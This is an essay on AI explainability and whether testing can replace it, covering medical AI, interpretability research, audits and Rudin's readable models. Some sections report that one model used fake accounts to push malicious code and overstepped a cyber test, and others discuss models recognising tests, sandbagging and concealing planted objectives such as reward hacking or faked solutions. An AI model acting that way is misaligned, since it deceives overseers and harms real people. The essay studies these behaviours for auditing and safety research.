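| All cases | 100% | 90% | 80% |

A patient with an unusual case should choose the human surgeon. A hospital that treats many such patients could gain nothing from the AI surgeon. If 60% of its cases were unusual, the AI and the human would each cure 76% of patients, and if more than 60% were unusual, the human would cure more.

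An account of how the AI surgeon works might help this patient guess whether it will cope with her case, but the cure rates for patients like her, which she lacks, would be more useful. Baeza-Yates himself concludes that the AI surgeon should probably be legal. He wants strict rules on training data, standard tests for bias, and warnings, like those that come with medicines, about which patients it doesn't suit. He would also require some level of explanation, even if the machine has to invent stories, because people need stories to feel safe. That seems a bad idea, because a comforting story could discourage a patient from asking for the missing cure rates.

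Baeza-Yates prefers a human surgeon with AI support, an option Hinton left out. Radiology has so far combined doctors and AI in this way. In 2016, Hinton said we should stop training new radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. According to The Decoder, he later accepted that AI was making radiologists more efficient and accurate instead of replacing them. A doctor using such a system has to decide when to overrule it, and its average success rate is little help with that decision.

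### Medicines and machines that came before their theory

Doctors have long relied on treatments they could not explain. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) quotes the philosopher Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without understanding how it relieved pain. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century, and are still uncertain why it works. If good results justify prescribing these drugs, they could also justify using a reliable AI system whose decisions no one can explain.

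London adds that explanations can do harm, because medical theories are often wrong. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much breast tissue as possible from women with cancer, because the theory of the time implied that this would make the disease less likely to return. They could explain this practice, but clinical trials later showed that the theory was false. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice".

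The comparison with drugs also shows how much evidence an unexplained treatment needs. Manufacturers test a new drug in stages before regulators approve it, and doctors report side effects afterwards. Many AI products have had no such scrutiny, so aspirin is a poor precedent for them. London would address this by having hospitals use a system only for tasks on which it has proved accurate, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep auditing it. Some defenders of black boxes in medicine ask for less. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, Hinton and the physician David Naylor urge doctors to embrace AI. The article includes the view that such systems are "not reasonably subject to the same type of testing" as drugs, although they still need validation and careful introduction.

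A drug's formula also stays the same from one hospital to the next, whereas a network that reads scans may do worse with a new scanner or different patients. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, argues that opacity is a problem in medicine so far as it threatens a model's ability to work in new settings and good decisions by clinicians and machines together. Hatherley (2025), in *Data over dialogue*, argues that London's "lethal prejudice" could instead be the preference for a more accurate black box, since a readable model might do more for patients' health, for instance if doctors misunderstood the black box's advice.

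*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* raises a different objection, that medicine involves relations between people, and an opaque system can leave patients without answers about their treatment. A doctor who doesn't know how aspirin works can still tell a patient why she is prescribing it, but she may be unable to say why a black box chose a treatment. This matters most when no doctor reviews the decision. In a 2025 review of the arguments on both sides, Blackman finds a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

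In his reply at the 2017 conference, LeCun points out that the telescope came before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics and the aeroplane before the theory of flight. He says this is because theorists tend to study simple things and take up a complex one only when it has become useful. He also argues that insisting on theory first can do harm. Machine learning researchers abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, although the networks often worked well, because nobody could guarantee that training would settle on a solution. He compares this to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there.

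The history is good evidence for letting people build things they don't yet understand. It is weaker evidence for letting them use those things on the public, since early steam boilers sometimes exploded and killed people who lived nearby. LeCun was also answering a complaint about missing mathematical theory. Explaining decisions is a different matter, because a complete theory of why training works wouldn't tell the loan applicant what counted against her.

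Aeroplanes also illustrate LeCun's point that an accurate model may have no intuitive explanation. Engineers can calculate the lift on a wing very precisely, even though the familiar short explanations of lift are incomplete or wrong. However, their equations come from general laws of physics and also apply to wings that nobody has built. The bank's network, by contrast, relies only on patterns in its past loans, which may not hold next year.

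LeCun proposes rigorous testing as a substitute for explanation. When Caruana brought up the pneumonia model at the 2017 debate, LeCun conceded only that testers have to be careful.

### Regulating results

Regulators could also avoid regulating how AI systems work internally, as David Weinberger, a researcher at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, proposes in an opinion article, *Don't Make AI Artificially Stupid in the Name of Transparency* (2018). In a longer version quoted by Quartz, he argues that people build models with few enough variables to understand. Machine learning can use far more, and may predict an illness accurately in a way that nobody can reduce to an explanation. If the law required an explanation, developers would have to give up some of the complexity that makes the system useful.

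Weinberger proposes that society decide what it wants a system to achieve and what it is willing to give up, such as whether self-driving cars should put speed or safety first, or whether a car should save one person if two others will die as a result. Once regulators or public pressure have settled such questions, companies can build their systems accordingly, and regulators can check the results. For the bank, lawmakers might limit the difference in refusal rates between comparable groups, and accept that lenders will lose some money. The regulator could check those rates without understanding the network.

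In *"Explaining" machine learning reveals policy challenges* (2020), Diane Coyle and Adrian Weller observe that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that policies had obscured. But in *The Tensions Between Explainable AI and Good Public Policy* (2020), Coyle doubts that anyone can reduce law and regulation to clear targets for an algorithm. Courts that set bail, for example, have to weigh a defendant's liberty against public safety, and lawmakers often settle for a word like "reasonable" because they can't agree on anything more exact. Coyle considers better explanation techniques necessary but not sufficient, and also wants government agencies to be open about how they use algorithms.

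Weinberger's proposal works best for harms that people can foresee and count, such as road deaths. It runs into the problem Doshi-Velez and Kim described, because a regulator can't set a limit for a harm nobody has thought of. Quartz also mentions cases where people will want to understand a particular failure, such as when NASA engineers have lost a satellite.

Weinberger has since become more radical. *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023) describes explanation as part of a Western wish to control the world, and calls the world itself "the ultimate black box". Regulators could adopt his earlier proposal without accepting any of this.

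### Explanation as a means

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a black box problem. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can say whether a given technical feature provides it. She also argues that people usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as avoiding discrimination, and that treating it as the goal leads them to overlook other solutions. Norvig's comparison of many loan decisions is one such solution, since it can reveal discrimination without anyone interpreting the network.

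Krishnan also distinguishes what caused an output from what would justify it. *Against Interpretability*, Pedeferri's (2021) summary of Krishnan's paper, quotes her comparison with someone who is asked for a reason and gives "an account of how their neurons are firing". A full list of the credit model's multiplications would be perfectly faithful, but the loan officer still couldn't tell from it whether 40% was a sensible estimate. Post-hoc methods can have the opposite fault of merely rationalising an output, a criticism that Babic, Cohen and Savulescu report in *Justifiability and AI*.

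Her complaint about vagueness may be answerable. In *What is Interpretability?* (2021), Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher attribute much of the confusion to treating interpretability and explainability as the same thing. They first define interpretation, then define interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation.

The argument about means and ends is harder to answer, but it only works where some other means exists. The bank can test for discrimination because it knows what discrimination would look like in its figures. To find faults that nobody has thought of, like the asthma pattern, people need a way to examine a model without knowing what they are looking for. Krishnan allows for this, and says her paper does not make a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

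### Networks too complex to summarise

All these arguments are compatible with the possibility that explanations might be available, but Hinton doubts that simple ones exist for many tasks. He said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether an image contained a pedestrian, somebody would have solved the problem long ago.

He developed the point in the 2024 interview. Suppose a network has to answer yes or no, and finds 600,000 weak regularities in the data that favour yes and 300,000 equally weak ones that favour no. The answer is clearly yes, but no single regularity matters much. An explanation that listed ten of them would cover less than 0.002% of the evidence for yes.

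Hinton adds that the effect of a unit deep inside a network depends on what the other units are doing. Similarly, the effect of late payments in the credit example depended on the applicant's debts. If it depended on 30 other facts, each either present or absent, there would be 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion, and late payments could have a different effect in each.

Hinton calls his 900,000 regularities an extreme case. Recognising pedestrians may well resemble it, but the pneumonia data did not, because a readable model predicted deaths as accurately as the best network. Even in the extreme case, a summary could be useful, just as a pollster can report that older voters favoured one candidate without listing every voter.

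Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and Laura Hiscott make a similar argument against mechanistic interpretability in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could grasp might take up less than a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If a text that short captured everything the model did, the model itself could probably be far smaller. Any such summary must therefore leave things out, and they expect it to omit the rare cases, where much of the risk lies.

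This means that no paragraph can explain everything a model does, but people seldom ask for one that does. An explanation of a single answer can be short, as when Anthropic's researchers traced the steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin. The point about rare cases is a more serious problem for Amodei's plan for a scan, because a model might deceive people only in unusual circumstances, which a summary of its ordinary behaviour could miss.

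Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the method's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. With one method, the maps barely changed when researchers set some of the network's layers to random values.
- One unit in BERT, a language model, seemed to respond to a particular kind of sentence. With a different set of sentences, the pattern disappeared.
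- Google DeepMind researchers spent months finding the units that a large model, Chinchilla, used for one task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those units accounted for less of the model's performance.
- Sparse autoencoders, which extract features from a network, did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were giving this work lower priority.

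Critics describe the returns so far as "roughly nonexistent". The examples are their own, but two leading teams later retreated from full reverse-engineering, which suggests that the critics were largely right about that goal.

They still want to look inside models. They favour representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many units and alters them, for example to make a model more honest or harder to attack. Hendrycks has worked on this method himself, so he isn't a neutral judge of it. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, agree that studying a system piece by piece doesn't reveal how it works as a whole. But they think safety requires understanding the whole system, and they want mechanistic interpretability to provide that.

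Hendrycks and Hiscott come closest to calling any explainability research a waste of effort, but they would scale back mechanistic interpretability, not end it. A customer may not need an explanation of a system that researchers badly need to understand. LeCun calls understanding a good thing and says it is the goal of many people in his field. Norvig values a better understanding of what networks do because it helps researchers fix them.

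Hinton has become much more worried about AI since he posed the surgeon question. He left Google in 2023, partly to speak freely about the danger of machines more intelligent than people. In the University of Toronto's *The Godfather in Conversation*, he urges young researchers to notice how few people are working to keep AI under control. By 2024 he wanted governments to make companies devote comparable resources to safety, though he still saw no reason to expect simple explanations.

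## Can testing replace explanation?

If no simple explanation of a network exists, as Hinton suspects, developers have to judge it by its behaviour. LeCun thinks rigorous testing is enough, but that depends on what a test can establish.

A test measures how well a system performs on cases like the test cases. If an AI surgeon cures 900 of 1,000 test patients, its cure rate for similar patients is very probably between 88% and 92%. No explanation of how the surgeon works could give a hospital that figure. But the figure holds only for similar patients, and a sample of 1,000 is too small to reveal a rare fault. If something goes badly wrong with one patient in 10,000, the test has about a 90% chance of including no such patient.

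Tests usually can't cover every case a system might face. *In Code We Trust?* (Bau, 2017) points out that 1,000 yes-or-no inputs can occur in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 302 digits, and that most real systems have far more inputs than that. A fair sample of test cases can make up for this, but only while the population it was drawn from stays the same. Bau adds that people keep changing the world, sometimes in order to beat the system being tested. He accepts that tests are enough where the world never changes and the possible cases are few.

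Bau concludes that a program should follow rules people can understand, so that they can anticipate its behaviour in situations nobody has tested. But people can understand a rule without being able to predict its effects. Anyone could read a rule that refuses loan applicants whose debts exceed half their income, but nobody could tell from reading it how many good borrowers it would turn away in a recession. Reading a rule gives people an idea of where problems might arise, but they still have to measure them.

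### When the AI surgeon becomes the worse choice

Hinton's AI surgeon cures 90% of patients and his human surgeon 80%. Suppose that every test patient was an ordinary case, and that the AI cures only 40% of patients with some condition that nobody thought to include. The human cures 80% of both groups. If a fraction *p* of a hospital's patients have the condition, the AI's overall cure rate, in per cent, is:

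90 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p* = 90 − 50*p*

This equals the human's 80% when 50*p* = 10, so *p* = 0.2. If more than 20% of patients have the condition, the hospital would do better with the human.

| Patients with the unforeseen condition | Cured by the AI | Cured by the human |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 80% |
| 10% | 85% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 30% | 75% | 80% |

Patients with the condition do worse with the AI even where it has the higher average cure rate. If they make up 10 of every 100 patients, the AI cures 4 of them and the human would cure 8. A hospital that could recognise them would send them to the human and everyone else to the AI, and would cure 89 of every 100 patients instead of the 85 the AI would cure alone.

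How soon the hospital finds out depends on whether anyone suspects the condition. Suppose a doctor wonders how well the AI works for children. In a trial with 50 children, it would cure about 20 instead of the expected 45, and the hospital would probably stop the trial well before the end. The trial would settle the question faster and more convincingly than any explanation could.

If nobody suspects a problem, the hospital has to learn of it from its results. When 30% of patients have the condition, the cure rate falls from 90% to 75%, which would stand out within about 100 patients. When only 2% have it, the rate falls to 89%, and the hospital might need 3,600 patients to be fairly sure the drop was not due to chance. By then it would have treated 72 patients with the condition, and the human would have cured about 29 more of them.

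An explanation might warn of a fault before the AI treats its first patient. If it showed that the AI locates a tumour's edge by a dye that some hospitals don't use, an engineer could predict trouble at those hospitals. But the explanation would have to include the dye, and the reader would have to know that not every hospital uses it. Someone would still need to run a trial to find out whether the cure rate without the dye was 40% or 85%. When nobody has foreseen a fault, explanation can therefore be quicker than testing at suggesting what to test, but testing is still needed to measure the fault's effect.

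### The hospital in the X-ray

Networks that read chest X-rays are a real example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 X-rays from three American hospital systems and trained networks on different groups of them. They tested the networks on new images from the same hospitals and on images from other hospitals. The networks had learned to tell which hospital an X-ray came from.

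Suppose that 300 of 1,000 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, and only 10 of 1,000 from another. A network that ignored the lungs and flagged every X-ray from the first hospital would catch 300 of the 310 cases, or 97%. It would also flag the 700 X-rays without pneumonia from that hospital, but a developer who saw only the combined results might still think it had learned something about pneumonia. It would be useless at either hospital alone, because it would flag every X-ray at the first and none at the second.

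A new set of test images from the same two hospitals would contain the same clue, so the network would do just as well on them. Images from a third hospital would expose its reliance on the clue. The remedy was therefore a wider test, which anyone who knows of the study can now run. Looking inside the network would help mainly afterwards, when a developer wants to know why it does badly at a new hospital.

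### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, which Hinton calls the "Volkswagen effect". Researchers call the ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness".

Asking a model whether it thinks it is being tested is unreliable, because the question itself is a clue. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) instead describes using probes, which are simple classifiers that estimate from a network's internal activity whether it represents something, such as the idea of a test. The results suggested that models may recognise many prompts in existing deception datasets as tests.

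*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use in all six models studied. Given one prompt of each kind, a probe at the best layer of each model could tell which was which more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paper also cites evidence that evaluation awareness grows with model size, in which case it is unlikely to go away.

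A score of 0.7 is well short of certainty, though, and a probe might pick up only differences in format that don't affect what the model does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses eight experiments on 37 openly available models to examine separately how models detect a test, whether this changes their behaviour on matters of safety, and whether they have recognised a test or only its format. It concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks, the field's standard tests, can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure.

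An incident in 2026 shows how hard it can be to interpret good behaviour in a test. In August, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on a test in which Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally restrict hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

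Here a test revealed a serious fault without anyone looking inside the model. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about why, as XenoSpectrum also reports. Better training may have improved them, or they may have recognised the test. Either would produce the same good results, but only better training would make the models safer in use. Running the same test another 1,000 times would measure the good behaviour more precisely, but it would not help the institute tell which explanation is correct.

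In July 2026 Anthropic faced a similar problem in audits that simulated real use. It chose its main case studies from runs in which the model did not mention an evaluation, and conceded that this was "far from enough to confidently rule out subtler forms" of awareness. Cotra (2026) complains more broadly, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' benchmarks.

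### Auditing a model with a secret

Researchers can check whether looking inside a network finds what tests miss. They plant a fault in a model, train the model to conceal it, and ask people who don't know the fault to find it. Samuel Marks led such an audit at Anthropic in 2025. The model's hidden objective was reward hacking, or doing whatever scores well in training instead of what the trainers want. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues.

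This is encouraging, because the researchers had trained the model not to reveal its objective. But four teams are too few to show how much each tool contributed, and the same people can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues also mention a less encouraging 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues. Investigators who could only question the models from outside could not reliably identify those that were sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on tests of their abilities.

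For a larger and repeatable comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They gave each copy of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or passing off fake solutions to programming problems as real ones. They implanted each behaviour in two ways, through documents describing it or through example conversations, and used two methods, one more effective than the other, to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

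| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Conversation and automated writing of users' messages | 53.2% |
| Conversation and automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Conversation and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

The three best tools all work without examining the model's internals. The first, text completion, has the model continue raw text instead of replying to a user, so it may reveal what it has learned to hide as an assistant. The second has the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the third, prefilling, makes it begin its answer with particular words. A helper model writes many different prompts for each tool. Without the helper, these tools did no better than ordinary conversation, because the agent used them too rarely or used them badly.

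In honesty steering, researchers compare a model's internal activity during honest and dishonest responses, then add the difference to its activity while it answers. The steered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false reports.

The five inspection tools together raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models trained more effectively not to confess. In one of the easier models, the agent identified a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts through conversation, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that displayed the concepts active inside the network. The tool clearly helped, but automated text completion did better, with 15 of 16. No inspection tool helped the agent identify another behaviour, which was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's own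 researchers. However, when the model had to write users' messages, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent inferred the behaviour from that.

Investigators can fail to follow up on a good clue. In the model that faked its programming solutions, an inspection tool showed concepts related to the format of programming competitions, but the agent investigating the model kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The doctors in the pneumonia project did better because they knew enough medicine to find the asthma pattern odd.

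This is probably the best evidence so far that clever questioning beats inspection, though the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is well behind the best models of late 2026, and a more capable investigator might learn more from the same clues. But the experiment may also overstate how well inspection works, because a narrow behaviour that researchers deliberately implant may leave clearer traces inside a network than one that arises by accident. In the hardest cases, where models had learned their behaviour from conversations and had the more effective training against confessing, no tool for questioning or inspection beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

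None of the 14 behaviours was to behave well whenever the model recognised a test. Inspection seems most necessary for finding that fault, and *AuditBench* does not show how well any tool would find it.

### What Google DeepMind learned from sparse autoencoders

The tool that displayed the concepts in *AuditBench* was a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent the activity inside a model as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary. It also learns to rebuild the original activity from those entries. Because so few entries are active at once, people can often name each one, such as "criticism of government".

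Nobody has a list of a language model's true concepts to compare with those a sparse autoencoder finds. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore asked whether sparse autoencoders could help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests, including those with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get round a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They hoped a detector built from a few meaningful concepts would handle the unfamiliar examples better than one that could use any pattern in the network.

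The results did not bear out this hope. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. One that used about 20 entries did well on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the new ones. The rival method, a linear probe, worked almost perfectly on both, and training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

In DeepMind's result, one method of reading the activity inside a network failed and another, the linear probe, clearly succeeded, though critics of mechanistic interpretability cite the result as a failure of the whole approach. The probe explains less than the method that failed. It gives a score for harmful intent without showing how the model represents harm or why a particular request counts as harmful. A developer can use it much as Norvig would want, by checking its results over many cases.

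The autoencoders did help by quickly exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training requests, such as whether a request ended in a bracket. The two sets came from different collections, and a detector could have learned to recognise the brackets instead of the harm, just as the X-ray networks learned to recognise the hospital. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before running the comparison, though they think they could plausibly have found them without autoencoders, given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simpler methods, so autoencoders in particular don't deserve much of the credit. Still, this is a good example of inspection catching a shortcut before any test had failed.

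By December 2025 the team had made this practical attitude its policy. Smith and the others now choose a problem that matters for safety, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and judge their methods by the results. They try simple methods first, such as prompting the model or training a probe, and use complicated ones only when those fail. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that this approach is unusual. They used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three major conferences, and 77% proposed a new method but only 11% included a study with users. Explanations need testing as much as models do, but 8 of the 34 respondents to their survey had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

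In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), the team's leader, Neel Nanda, describes Anthropic's research on evaluation awareness in its Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Researchers find the pattern of activity that distinguishes tests from real use, suppress it, and run the test again. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test.

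This approach combines inspection with testing. Both are needed because a probe can't show how the model would behave, and an ordinary test can't show what it would do if it treated the situation as real. But steering can also create faults, as it did when models in *AuditBench* confessed to things they had not done. So if a steered model misbehaves, researchers need to check whether suppressing an unrelated pattern has the same effect.

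### What the evidence can rule out

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. It describes undetected, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour as "very unlikely". It bases its argument on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes deliberately designed to go wrong, the way the company trained its current models, and an assessment of those models. It also acknowledges that evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes, and that models may have stronger hidden abilities.

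Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

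The review was fairly light and was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that the company redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

Their reasoning depends on the difference between what a model can do and what it is inclined to do. Tests are much better at measuring ability. If a model tries hard to break into a network and fails every time, it probably can't do it, even if it knows it is being tested. Good conduct in a test is weaker evidence about inclinations, since a badly inclined model might behave just as well. Even the evidence about ability assumes that the model is trying, and in the sandbagging audit, questioning the models from outside was not enough to identify those that weren't.

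This reassurance will not last long, because it depends on a limitation that shrinks with each new generation of models. A reliable scan like the one Amodei hopes for in his essay would give better grounds for confidence. Nobody has one yet, and the *AuditBench* results suggest that current tools are far from providing it.

### Matching the method to the fault

Testing is the right method for any fault that someone can describe and recreate. Examples include a bank's model refusing some groups more often than others, an X-ray model misreading images from an unfamiliar hospital, and an AI surgeon getting worse results with children. Inspecting a model might suggest that it will do badly in these cases, but only a test can show how badly.

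The case for inspecting a model's internals is stronger than the case for testing when the model behaves differently if it recognises a test, or when it hides an ability. More realistic tests can help, but a capable model may still recognise them, and developers can't easily tell when it has. In these cases the argument for inspection is better than its track record, so for now it justifies a good deal of research but not relying on an inspection that has found nothing.

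Shortcuts in the data usually call for both testing and explanation. The asthma pattern, the hospital marks and the stray brackets were all easy to test for once somebody had thought of them, and inspecting what a model has learned is one way to get such ideas. A readable model or a simple probe may be as useful for this as a full explanation of the network.

Developers can also monitor a system after release and correct faults they missed. How well this works depends on how much harm occurs before anyone notices. A bank that finds it has refused good applicants can change its network and write to those applicants. A hospital might fail to cure dozens of patients with a rare, unforeseen condition before it discovers the fault. If a model causes a catastrophe, there may be no chance to correct it afterwards.

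## Does explainability cost performance or improve it?

An explanation produced after the output doesn't change the output. If the bank runs SHAP on its network, the applicant's risk is still 40%, and the only difference is the extra time and computing. In *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) timed one version of SHAP at about 54 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.03 seconds for a model that produces explanations as part of its predictions. In *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, Sarkar (2022) adds that cloud companies charge by the amount of computing, so some users may be unable to afford explanations even where the benefits would justify them.

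The question is harder when developers change the system itself to make it understandable. Explainability competes with intelligent behaviour if the change makes the system perform worse, but if performance improves, even someone who cares only about behaviour has a reason to want explainability.

### Three rules against COMPAS

DARPA's 2016 call for proposals included a chart in which the most accurate kinds of model were the hardest to explain. Cynthia Rudin objects that the chart wasn't based on data and that its axes have no units. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict. Her main claim is that deep networks usually do no better than much simpler models on tables in which every column means something by itself, such as age or number of late payments. In her work on healthcare,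 criminal justice, energy and finance, she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box.

Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors into account, and its owner keeps the calculation secret. Rudin compares it with a short list of rules that a program called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for:

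- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else.

CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of adding a rule. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports a comparison with λ set at 0.005, so an extra rule had to correct at least 5 more predictions in every 1,000. Over ten rounds of testing, the rule lists were right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Results varied by nearly two percentage points from round to round, so the half-point difference means nothing. Both methods also wrongly flagged Black people much more often than white people. Anyone can read the rules, but that doesn't make them fair.

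Short rules also need fewer inputs, which leaves fewer chances for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the answers on a 130-question form, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). Rudin reports that such errors occur with COMPAS and have sometimes determined whether a person got bail.

COMPAS is a rather weak point of comparison, however. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could understand it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that keeping the model secret didn't make it more accurate, but it provides little evidence about deep networks.

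Credit data provide a better test. In 2018 FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, give the accuracy of several kinds of model on the competition's data:

| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees voting together) | 69.7% |
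| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many trees, each correcting the last) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |

The additive model is readable and, if anything, did best. A single decision tree with seven endings was right about 72% of the time. The judges gave a prize to a readable model, although the organisers had not asked for one. The task is almost exactly the bank's problem, and a loan officer could read the seven-ending tree from one sheet of paper.

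### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin's explanation starts from the fact that very different models often do about equally well on the same data. Let L(f) be the error of a model f, let f* be the best model in the class under consideration, and let ε be a small extra error that the user will accept. The near-equally good models are all those for which

L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε

If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and the user will accept one percentage point more, the Rashomon set contains every model with an error rate of 28% or less. It is named after Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the set by error on the training data, so an analyst still has to test any chosen model on new cases.

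A large set of good models is more likely to contain a simple one, provided that simple models can roughly imitate complicated ones. We can think of every possible model as a point on a map, with similar models close together and simple ones scattered throughout. If the good models cover a wide region, it almost certainly includes some simple ones, whereas a tiny patch probably includes none. This is a reason to look for a good simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists for any particular dataset.

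Finding a compact model can take a lot of computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, and those that explicitly aimed for compact models took significantly longer to train. But some programs can now list many good models for the same data. For the COMPAS data, one program produced the 1,365 best small decision trees, and a court could pick the fairest with little or no loss of accuracy.

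Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise in the outcomes helps to make these sets large. Suppose that 30 of every 100 loan applicants with identical records will default because they lose their jobs. The best any model can do is predict that all 100 will repay, which is wrong for 30 of them. A deep network can't do better, because the records don't show who will lose a job. Any pattern it does find is probably an accident of the training data, and analysts who notice this tend to switch to simpler models.

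Equally accurate models can rely on different information, which makes it hard to say what "really" counted against an applicant. Rudin and her colleagues scrambled one column of the FICO data at a time to see how much each model depended on it. Scrambling the column for how much of their available revolving credit people were using raised the logistic regression's error measure by 23%, but made no difference to the additive model. Two banks with equally accurate models could therefore give the same applicant different reasons for a rejection, and both could be describing their models truthfully.

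### How much accuracy readable models lose

Recent tests on tabular data give different answers. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues used an American health survey with 442,067 respondents to predict who had ever had a heart attack. Their readable model was an explainable boosting machine, a modern version of the additive model from the pneumonia project, with a curve for each fact and for some pairs of facts. Given one person who had had a heart attack and one who hadn't, it ranked the first as the higher risk 84.3% of the time. The best black box managed 84.4%, but took 19 minutes to score 88,413 people, while the readable model took a tenth of a second. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that transparency "cost nothing measurable".

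The choice of questions mattered about fifty times as much. Every model's score rose by about five points when the data included an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which may be consequences of a heart attack. A developer who kept those columns would have got an impressive score with any kind of model, but the model would have been useless for screening people whom no doctor had yet examined.

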